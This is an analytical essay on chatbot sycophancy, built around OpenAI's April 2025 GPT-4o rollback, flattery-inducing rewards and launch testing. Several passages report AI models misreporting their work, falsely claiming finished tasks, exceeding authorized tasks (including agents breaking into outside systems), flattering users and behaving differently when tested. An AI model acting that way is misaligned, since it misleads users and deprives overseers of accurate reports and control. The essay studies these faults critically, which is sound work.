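A reward against flattery, like Erasmus' punishments, works only on flattery that the judge recognizes. Extending the invented example of a diluted signal shows what happens to the rest. In that example, a model flatters half the time before training, and a thumbs weight of 0.4 gives flattering answers a reward advantage of 0.16. Suppose four in five flattering answers are blatant and one in five is subtle, and an automated grader takes 0.5 off the reward of the blatant ones but misses the subtle ones. The table shows the model's answers after training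 at the same optimization strength of 5.

| Training | Frank | Blatantly flattering | Subtly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Thumbs weight 0.4 | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Thumbs weight 0.4, with the grader's penalty | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Thumbs weight 0.1, no penalty | 79% | 17% | 4% |

The penalty reduces flattery overall but doubles the subtle kind, because users still reward it with their approval and the penalty has removed most of the obvious flattery that competed with it. Lowering the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reduces both kinds. Steven Adler had worried about this kind of hidden flattery.

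In Kirgis and colleagues' independent test of GPT-5, praise fell much more than pushback rose, which fits this pattern. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so the test doesn't show that the sycophancy score caused the pattern.

OpenAI had a better way to train against a related fault, in which a model falsely claims to have finished a task. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool the model needed was disabled, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The model was deceptive on 17 percent of coding tasks with such an obstacle, compared with 47 percent for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. When browsing tools were broken, the rate was 11 percent, compared with 61 percent for o3.

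This works because OpenAI creates the obstacle, so it knows the truth before the model reports. Prendergast's manager can't do this because no one will ever learn more about the number she is trying to estimate. Some flattery could be tested this way, for instance with business plans that contain a fatal arithmetic error, but a family quarrel has no known right answer to check the model's response against.

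A model's obedience can still make it less honest. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5.2 models, reports that the reasoning model was more willing than earlier ones to invent an answer about a missing image. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, and the model followed the instruction when it should have admitted that it saw no image.

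### Testing before launch

OpenAI tested its next major release, GPT-5, which came three months after the rollback, for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found 69 percent less sycophancy than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less among paying users.

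In April 2025, OpenAI's trial showed that users liked HH, but it didn't measure how much HH flattered them. Measuring sycophancy in A/B tests corrects that failure. GPT-5's sycophancy scores are less independent than they look, because OpenAI had just trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, and the system card doesn't make clear whether a different grader judged the results.

Later cards report less about sycophancy. The GPT-5.2 card, from December 2025, includes safety results on mental health and on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but no separate score for sycophancy. The same is true of the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the models that ChatGPT began using on August 6, 2026. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the result, but outsiders can't compare models without published scores.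 Emotional reliance results aren't a substitute, because ChatGPT can approve a user's bad plan in a single conversation without the user becoming dependent on it.

The August tests improve on earlier ones by simulating difficult users over many turns and checking every reply. This matters because models mostly give in after the first reply, as Pulipaka and colleagues found.

OpenAI has also developed a test that does not depend on whether users like the replies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and had an automated grader label the results. OpenAI used these labels to forecast how often the model would produce prohibited content, such as harassment, and published the forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, half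 the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.2 of the rates in real use.

Replaying conversations is the closest OpenAI has come to an impersonal measure. If it had done this with HH in April 2025 and counted flattering replies, the testers would have had a figure to weigh against the A/B result. The method would still miss flattery that builds up over a conversation, because an older model wrote all the earlier replies.

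### Choosing a courtier

OpenAI's promise of several personalities goes against most human remedies for flattery, because it gives the person who enjoys flattery more control over it. Someone who likes praise can choose the friendliest setting, and his choice also shows the model what he wants to hear. According to prediction 2, advisers conform more when they know more about what the evaluator thinks, so this should make the flattery worse.

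Machiavelli's prince chooses his own advisers, and a user can similarly choose the "candid" personality while calm and get frank answers later when upset. Machiavelli thought such a choice works only for a prince with good sense, and the users who most need candor are probably the least likely to choose it.

The danger also depends on what the setting changes. Cheng and colleagues found that people were swayed by replies that took their side, whether the tone was warm or neutral. If "friendly" changes only the tone, it does little harm. If it also makes the model more likely to agree, OpenAI is offering sycophancy as an option. In its April post, OpenAI promised users this control only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible," which lets it keep the model equally honest in every setting.

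The alpha phase could be useful because volunteers who want to give direct feedback are probably more critical than the average user. Mark Chen's remark that only a few power users flagged the sycophancy in April suggests that such people notice it first. If 2 percent of volunteers would notice and report a fault, the chance that at least one of 200 would do so is about 98 percent (1 − 0.98^200). In an A/B test, the same few people would hardly move the average. OpenAI gets this benefit only if it reads the complaints, because just asking volunteers which version they prefer would make the alpha phase another small A/B test.

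The effect of OpenAI's "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default flattery also depends on what people are asked. People asked how a chatbot should treat users in general are like onlookers at court, and most would probably ask for honesty, while people rating replies to their own questions are in the king's position. The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined may reflect this difference, since Community Alignment's international annotators favored agreement much less than Chatbot Arena's voters, who were judging answers to their own questions.

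OpenAI has followed through on announcing small changes. By late 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed separate notices for incremental updates, including one for a change to its GPT-6 Luna model on October 29. OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, and the August 2026 card reports a test on which the new model did worse than the old one.

### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's commitment to block launches is the fix that most resembles a remedy for flattery in organizations. On May 2 OpenAI promised to treat "hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality" as possible reasons to hold back a model, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good," which was almost exactly the situation with HH.

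OpenAI's testers resemble Machiavelli's counsellors, since both are small groups of experts who are asked for a frank opinion before a decision. OpenAI's promise to let the testers' doubts block a launch goes further than Machiavelli did, because his counsellors could only advise. But the commitment is self-imposed and gives the testers no veto. Managers who want the launch still decide whether a doubt is serious enough to stop it, much as Machiavelli's remedy depends on the prince's own good sense.

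A firmer rule would make managers find out why testers object to an update before launching it. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, testers complained about 24 percent of all updates, and a quarter of those had a serious flaw. At those rates, OpenAI would have to delay about one update in four, and three out of every four delayed updates would have no serious flaw.

Three months after the promise, OpenAI reorganized the team most likely to use what it had promised. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), which relays TechCrunch's report on an August staff memo, Model Behavior's roughly 14 researchers joined the larger Post Training team and now report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. OpenAI confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, who had founded Model Behavior, left it to start a group that prototypes new ways for people to work with AI. Another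 account of the memo, *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, lists reducing sycophancy among Model Behavior's responsibilities.

The merger could help Model Behavior's staff raise problems earlier. They voiced their doubts about HH when OpenAI had nearly finished the update, but inside Post Training they can object while colleagues are still choosing the reward signals. The merger could also make them less independent, because they now report to the head of the group whose work they judge. The Next Web describes the same dispute in 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety work under research. Chen argued that the safety team would take part in decisions from the start rather than serve as a final checkpoint, and critics answered that it would be less independent.

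Having a say early in development is probably the better way to prevent a flattering model, while independence is probably the better way to stop one that is nearly ready and popular with users. In April OpenAI failed to stop such a model, so on balance the merger weakened independence, the remedy it had most needed.

Other internal critics have moved too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI dispersed the seven people whose job was to promote its founding mission. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company denied breaking up the team that handles the most severe risks. Neither team's job was to judge ChatGPT's manner, so we can learn little about flattery from either case.

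In August 2026 OpenAI faced a choice a little like the one over HH. In tests with simulated users, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it was replacing. But trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI launched the model. This was a better decision than the one in April 2025, because the trial measured the harm in question, while HH's trial had measured whether users were pleased.

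A trial can still miss rare harms, as in prediction 5. OpenAI forecast that about 0.02 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in July would be prohibited mental health content. If bad replies about self-harm are as rare, 100,000 replies from the old model should contain about 20. If the new model produced 50 percent more, its sample would contain about 30, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. OpenAI would need closer to a million replies from each model to be confident. Its system card doesn't give the sample size next to this result.

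### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

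A model that reports success when it has failed comes close to sycophancy, because it gives evaluators the answer they hope for about something they can't easily check. Exceeding a task's limits, without misreporting the work, isn't sycophancy.

The decision fits the 2025 commitment in some respects. Deception was on the May 2025 list of faults that could block a launch. OpenAI also gave up a model that had improved on "model laziness," or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a trade-off between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits.

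The stated reason was not dangerous capability either. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra both reached the higher of the two cybersecurity risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI still released both with safeguards, whereas it stopped another launch because of the model's behavior.

But the difficult part of the 2025 commitment was acting on testers' doubts when users liked the model. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had bad results from its own tests, and the press reports mention no A/B test with favorable results. Managers find it much easier to trust a poor score than a colleague's feeling that something is off.

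OpenAI also had strong reasons unrelated to flattery not to release the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* recounts that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance system, and had targeted U.S. government websites. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also called for slower development and had recently paused training of its most capable models. Releasing an agent known to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend.

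OpenAI's treatment of an earlier model supports this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, before it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and acknowledged in the system card that the model went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The same kind of fault helped stop a launch in September.

GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse, and its predecessor had also set a higher standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the incidents are the most likely main cause of the decision. The 2025 commitment may have made it easier to treat a model's behavior as a reason to withhold it, but the case doesn't show that OpenAI would now withhold a model that flatters its users and is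 popular with them.

OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further with rewards for the right behavior. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model has a fault similar to one of those that held back GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which draws on the system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol more often leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work.

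OpenAI disclosed the fault, which may be milder this time, and said it was investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than with users, a good sycophancy score is weaker evidence that it is ready to launch.

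## Objections to the comparison and rival explanations

Even if all eight predictions come true, the comparison with courtiers could be a poor explanation of the April 2025 update, because something simpler might account for the same facts. Critics have objected that a chatbot has no motive to flatter and that its users don't have a ruler's power. Other researchers explain agreeable chatbots without comparing them to courtiers.

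### What the deer was for

Niu makes the strongest published case for the comparison in *The Chancellor Trap*, using the story of Zhao Gao, the Qin chancellor who called a deer a horse. Niu argues that Zhao Gao was testing loyalty in public, not trying to fool anyone, and that the test worked because the claim was absurd. Officials who agreed with it would go along with anything, and those who said "deer" had shown that they cared more about the facts than about the chancellor. The prosecutions that followed taught everyone at court that honesty would be punished. The officials could still recognize a deer, but the emperor could no longer learn much from what they told him.

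Niu describes chatbot training as giving honest answers low scores, and therefore makes the testable claim that a chatbot's answers will depend more on how the user phrases a question than on the facts. This claim is too strong, because the chatbots that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately only about a third of the time, even when the writer seemed closed to disagreement.

Niu also describes two quieter ways of controlling a ruler, neither of which required flattery. In the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first, so a report of famine could arrive after he had approved a military campaign. In the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and emperors mostly approved the drafts because writing a new reply took more work. The Tang case resembles OpenAI's launch decision in one respect,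 since managers never saw a figure for how much HH flattered people to compare with the A/B result. But they lacked that figure because OpenAI hadn't measured it, not because someone had withheld it.

Niu's statistics are about governments and aren't evidence about flattery. In ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, publicly recorded AI failures were less likely after a government had expanded its online services, though the stricter of two tests uses only six countries. Niu concedes that these governments may simply be safer. An official who solves problems and one who hides them can have the same clean record, which Niu calls observational equivalence. This idea explains more about April 2025 than the deer story does, because prediction 4, that the evaluator's satisfaction hides the problem, applies the same idea to praise.

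### A courtier without ambition

Zhao Gao was planning a revolt, and his officials were afraid of him. A chatbot has no such motives, and Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that "sycophancy" is therefore the wrong word. They trace it to ancient Athens, where a *sykophantes*, literally someone who shows figs, was probably an informer who accused people of illegally exporting figs. The meaning later shifted from false accuser to deceiver to flatterer, but the word always described a person acting for a purpose. They prefer "complacency," meaning that a model lets the user's claims stand because its training favors agreement over correction.

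They apply this to GPT-4o, although they summarize OpenAI's statement loosely. They write that human raters had rewarded cheerful answers and that the reward model had learned from this, whereas OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and called users' preference for agreement a likely amplifier. Their main argument, that if anyone was sycophantic it was the people who built the product, doesn't depend on this summary. Some developers train an agreeable model by accident, and others deliberately keep users comfortable so that they will come back. No one has shown that OpenAI wanted HH to flatter people, so the April update looks more like an accident, but OpenAI did choose HH partly because users came back to it.

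Germani and Spitale worry that people who think of a chatbot as having a bad character will try to teach it better manners instead of changing the rewards used to train it. OpenAI first tried a fix of this kind, a prompt telling the model to avoid flattery, but began withdrawing the model the next day.

Their own word, complacency, has problems too. It ordinarily means self-satisfaction, which a language model also lacks, and it is too passive for what ChatGPT did. A merely complacent adviser would not have challenged the man who was stopping his medication, but ChatGPT told him it was proud of him. Ye and colleagues note that dictionaries still define sycophancy by insincere praise, power and self-interest, but that recent AI research mostly uses the word for a pattern in a model's answers, without assuming a motive. This convention is reasonable because researchers can rarely observe intent.

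The best reply to the objection is Prendergast's model of yes-men, which doesn't assume ambition or fear. In the model, a worker's pay depends on his manager's opinion, and he only has to give the report that pays best. Training can produce the same result even if the chatbot wants nothing, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. A chatbot can also have something like the worker's private finding, since it may answer a question correctly when the user offers no opinion but incorrectly when the user suggests a wrong answer.

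This reply is weaker than it seems because the trade-off between effort and honesty in Prendergast's model has no direct counterpart in ChatGPT's training. Prendergast's manager pays a bonus to make the worker try harder, and conformity is a side effect, whereas OpenAI didn't use thumbs ratings to make ChatGPT try harder.

Prendergast's worker also responds to his situation. If his manager leaves the room and an auditor promises to keep his answer private, he has no reason to misreport what he found. But a chatbot's training affects its answers in every conversation, including those that nobody rates. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes a similar test of four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered factual multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. The researchers told it either that the user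 would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The models shifted toward the user's wrong answer about equally in both cases, although a separate check showed that they could identify who would see their answers.

A human yes-man would have been franker with the grader. The test is a little weak, because the researchers told the models in both cases that only correctness counted, so the models had nothing to gain by pleasing the user, but they still deferred to the user. Remedies that make an adviser feel safe, such as anonymity or a promise not to punish him, therefore do little for a chatbot, but changing the reward in training is still a relevant remedy.

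The objection about motive may also weaken as models improve. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of human extinction from AI, reported no "mature, consistent, strategic preference" for winning affirmation from users, only local behaviors that push in that direction. But Ye and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple interactions later sought reward in more strategic ways, and standard safety training didn't reliably prevent this.

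### Flattery without a throne

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) object to the comparison because power works differently in the two cases. People flatter within hierarchies, as employees do with supervisors or advisers with politicians, and they adjust the flattery to the person and their shared history. An AI model's agreement comes from statistical tendencies that apply to every user and topic. It also runs only one way, since users have no reason to flatter the model. Du and colleagues add that a skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise, while a chatbot mostly responds after the user reveals an opinion or feeling.

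This seems to contradict prediction 7, that flattery goes to those with the power to reward it. But Du and colleagues' examples of unequal relationships include a salesperson and a customer, who resemble ChatGPT and its user much more than a courtier and a king do. Users have power over ChatGPT through their ratings, though each has very little and some have far more than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten users prefer frank answers but rate only one answer in a hundred, while the remaining tenth love praise and rate one answer in five. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly over all users, those who prefer frankness rate 9 of them and those who love praise rate 20. A tenth of the users therefore supplies more than two thirds of the ratings, and everybody gets a chatbot that suits that tenth. Prediction 7 still holds in a changed form, with the flattery meant for frequent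 raters but reaching everyone. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, because the company hasn't published which users rate answers.

Du and colleagues' claim that AI flattery is mainly reactive fits a chatbot that gives in when challenged. It fits the withdrawn version, HH, less well, since OpenAI's testers complained that it was too eager to keep conversations going. Du and colleagues make a stronger point about onlookers. Human flattery often happens in meetings or at social gatherings, where others can laugh at it, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. A flattered user may be worse off than a flattered king, because nobody else can see that he is being fooled. In April 2025, other people saw the flattery only when users posted their conversations.

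The link between power and flattery may also run in reverse. *A Simple Model of AI Psychosis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that sycophancy, including from humans, signals to its recipient that he has high status. A king is already important when courtiers flatter him, but a chatbot's flattery may make an ordinary user feel important. Others on LessWrong argued in August 2025 that yes-men had made rulers and chief executives lose touch with reality long before chatbots did it to ordinary people. On their account, a leader keeps those who agree with him and lets the others go, until nobody near him reports bad news. Their favorite example is Vladimir Putin, who they say expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 because his advisers had told him to expect one.

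The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't check what Putin's advisers told him, and he may have had other reasons to invade. Even if it is right, it concerns the effects of flattery on people, so it can't show that chatbots and courtiers flatter for the same reason. The harm may also differ. A chief executive still sees sales figures, which eventually contradict his yes-men, while a person with a private theory of the universe may never meet anything that contradicts his chatbot. A dictator, though, can make the people around him act as if his beliefs were true.

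### A flawed measure

Niu also relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law explains GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 more plainly, without the comparison to courtiers and kings. Thumbs ratings measure helpfulness imperfectly, so training that raises them will also favor anything else that earns a thumbs-up, whether or not it helps the user.

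The flawed-measure explanation also covers cases that yes-man theory doesn't, such as the farewells that Meta's thumbs-up model favored. Niu mentions a case that involved no flattery, in which a widely used health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority.

But Goodhart's law predicts only that something will go wrong. To predict what, one has to know how the measure is flawed. In yes-man theory, the flaw is that the score is the opinion of the person receiving the advice, so the errors should lean toward what he already believes and please him. In the health case, the patients who lost out hadn't set the score, and outside researchers could find the fault by auditing the algorithm. A flattered user has given the high score himself, so he is especially unlikely to report a fault.

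Still, anyone who knows Goodhart's law and knows that people like agreement can work most of this out without Prendergast. His model adds a way to separate honest learning from conformity, and the older writers describe what happens when someone tries to remove the flatterer.

To distinguish the two accounts more sharply, researchers could train one chatbot on ratings from the people who asked the questions and another on ratings from strangers who read the same answers. Goodhart's law predicts that both will exploit flaws in the ratings. Yes-man theory predicts that the first will learn to agree with the asker's beliefs more than the second, much as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjectured.

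### Warmth without ratings

A chatbot may also become agreeable because its developer wants it to be warm, even if users' ratings play no part. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. OpenAI wanted a supportive personality for ChatGPT, whose prompt in April 2025 reportedly included an instruction to match the user's vibe.

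Warmth explains the timing poorly, and OpenAI has ruled out the line about the user's vibe as the cause. A warm personality better explains the milder flattery users complained about at the start of 2025. But warmth isn't fully independent of approval, since companies make chatbots warm largely because customers like it. Warmth also doesn't have to bring agreement, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-6 Astra for both warmth and accuracy.

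### Agreement as learning

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that when a chatbot accepts a user's false claim, it is giving the claim too much weight as evidence. This rival explanation gives the user's approval a much smaller role. None of the three is skeptical about sycophancy in general. Shapira had helped work out when training on approval increases agreement, and Cheng had led the experiments on chatbots that side with users in their quarrels.

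Any sensible adviser learns from what people tell him. Suppose a chatbot gives a 90 percent probability to the first of two possible answers, and a user says the second is right. If the user is right 60 percent of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, lowers that probability only to 86 percent, and the chatbot should keep its answer. If the user is right 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to 32 percent, and the chatbot should switch. A chatbot that switches in both cases overestimates the less accurate user, but it could do that without any tendency to flatter.

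To test this, Shapira and colleagues took questions that the four models had answered correctly, added a claim in favor of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. A courtier would probably side with the king over a credible source. But the models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party who made the same claim, so the user did have some extra influence.

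This explanation also gives a reason why a cure for sycophancy should have drawbacks, as in prediction 8. In another comparison, half of the suggestions would have corrected a model's mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestions only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less willing to follow reliable sources.

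Shapira and colleagues then examined the weights of two small, publicly available models. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers. In each model, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' false claims and set them to zero. This agreement fell and general ability hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights behind learning from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 they found were the same ones.

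The explanation works for factual questions but much less well for the April 2025 episode. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring to false claims shares a mechanism with overpraising people's work or excessively validating their personal judgments and moral views. Ye and colleagues report research showing that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so developers can adjust one without the other. Praise was HH's best-known fault, and the man who asked about a soggy cereal cafe hadn't claimed anything that ChatGPT could mistake for evidence.

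Chatbots were also learning from their users' claims long before April, so something else must have changed. That could be training on approval, which rewards a model for giving the user's word more weight than it deserves. In that case the two explanations are compatible, since the updating account describes how a chatbot handles a claim and the approval account gives one reason it handles users' claims badly.

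### Warnings before April 2025

AI researchers had written several warnings before the April 2025 incident, and a theory gets more credit for a warning given beforehand than for an explanation given afterward.

- In 2021 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warned of "sycophant" models that would do whatever pleased people in the short term.
- In 2022 Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez published tests showing that, as Niu summarizes them, models adjusted their political views to the user they seemed to be talking to. Germani and Spitale add that larger models could be more prone to this.
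- In 2023 Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to people's preference for answers that match their beliefs. That October, according to the timeline in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, the pseudonymous writer Janus observed that training on human feedback seemed to induce sycophancy.
- In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on simulated users' feedback and got manipulation and deception. Of all these warnings, theirs came closest to describing what OpenAI did with its thumbs signal.
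- OpenAI's own Model Spec had a section against sycophancy, and some of its staff had warned colleagues about overusing signals of user preference.

AI researchers did forecast that training on approval could produce flattery, but they rarely drew on theories of yes-men. Most of them explained it as specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its training objective but misses the purpose. This is the same explanation as the flawed-measure account. In 2025, Du and colleagues were still urging AI researchers to connect their work with the established research on human flattery.

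Cotra came closest to making the comparison with advisers. She compared AI developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, when some of the applicants are sycophants. Erasmus' young prince has much the same problem, but her essay argues by analogy and doesn't use the economists' results.

Prendergast's paper is more than 30 years older than the update, but whoever selected the eight predictions from the literature already knew what HH had done. The same literature includes Kim and Ryu's work on "no-men," who defy instructions in order to look competent. Someone who had started from that work in 2024 could have predicted a chatbot that contradicts its users to impress them.
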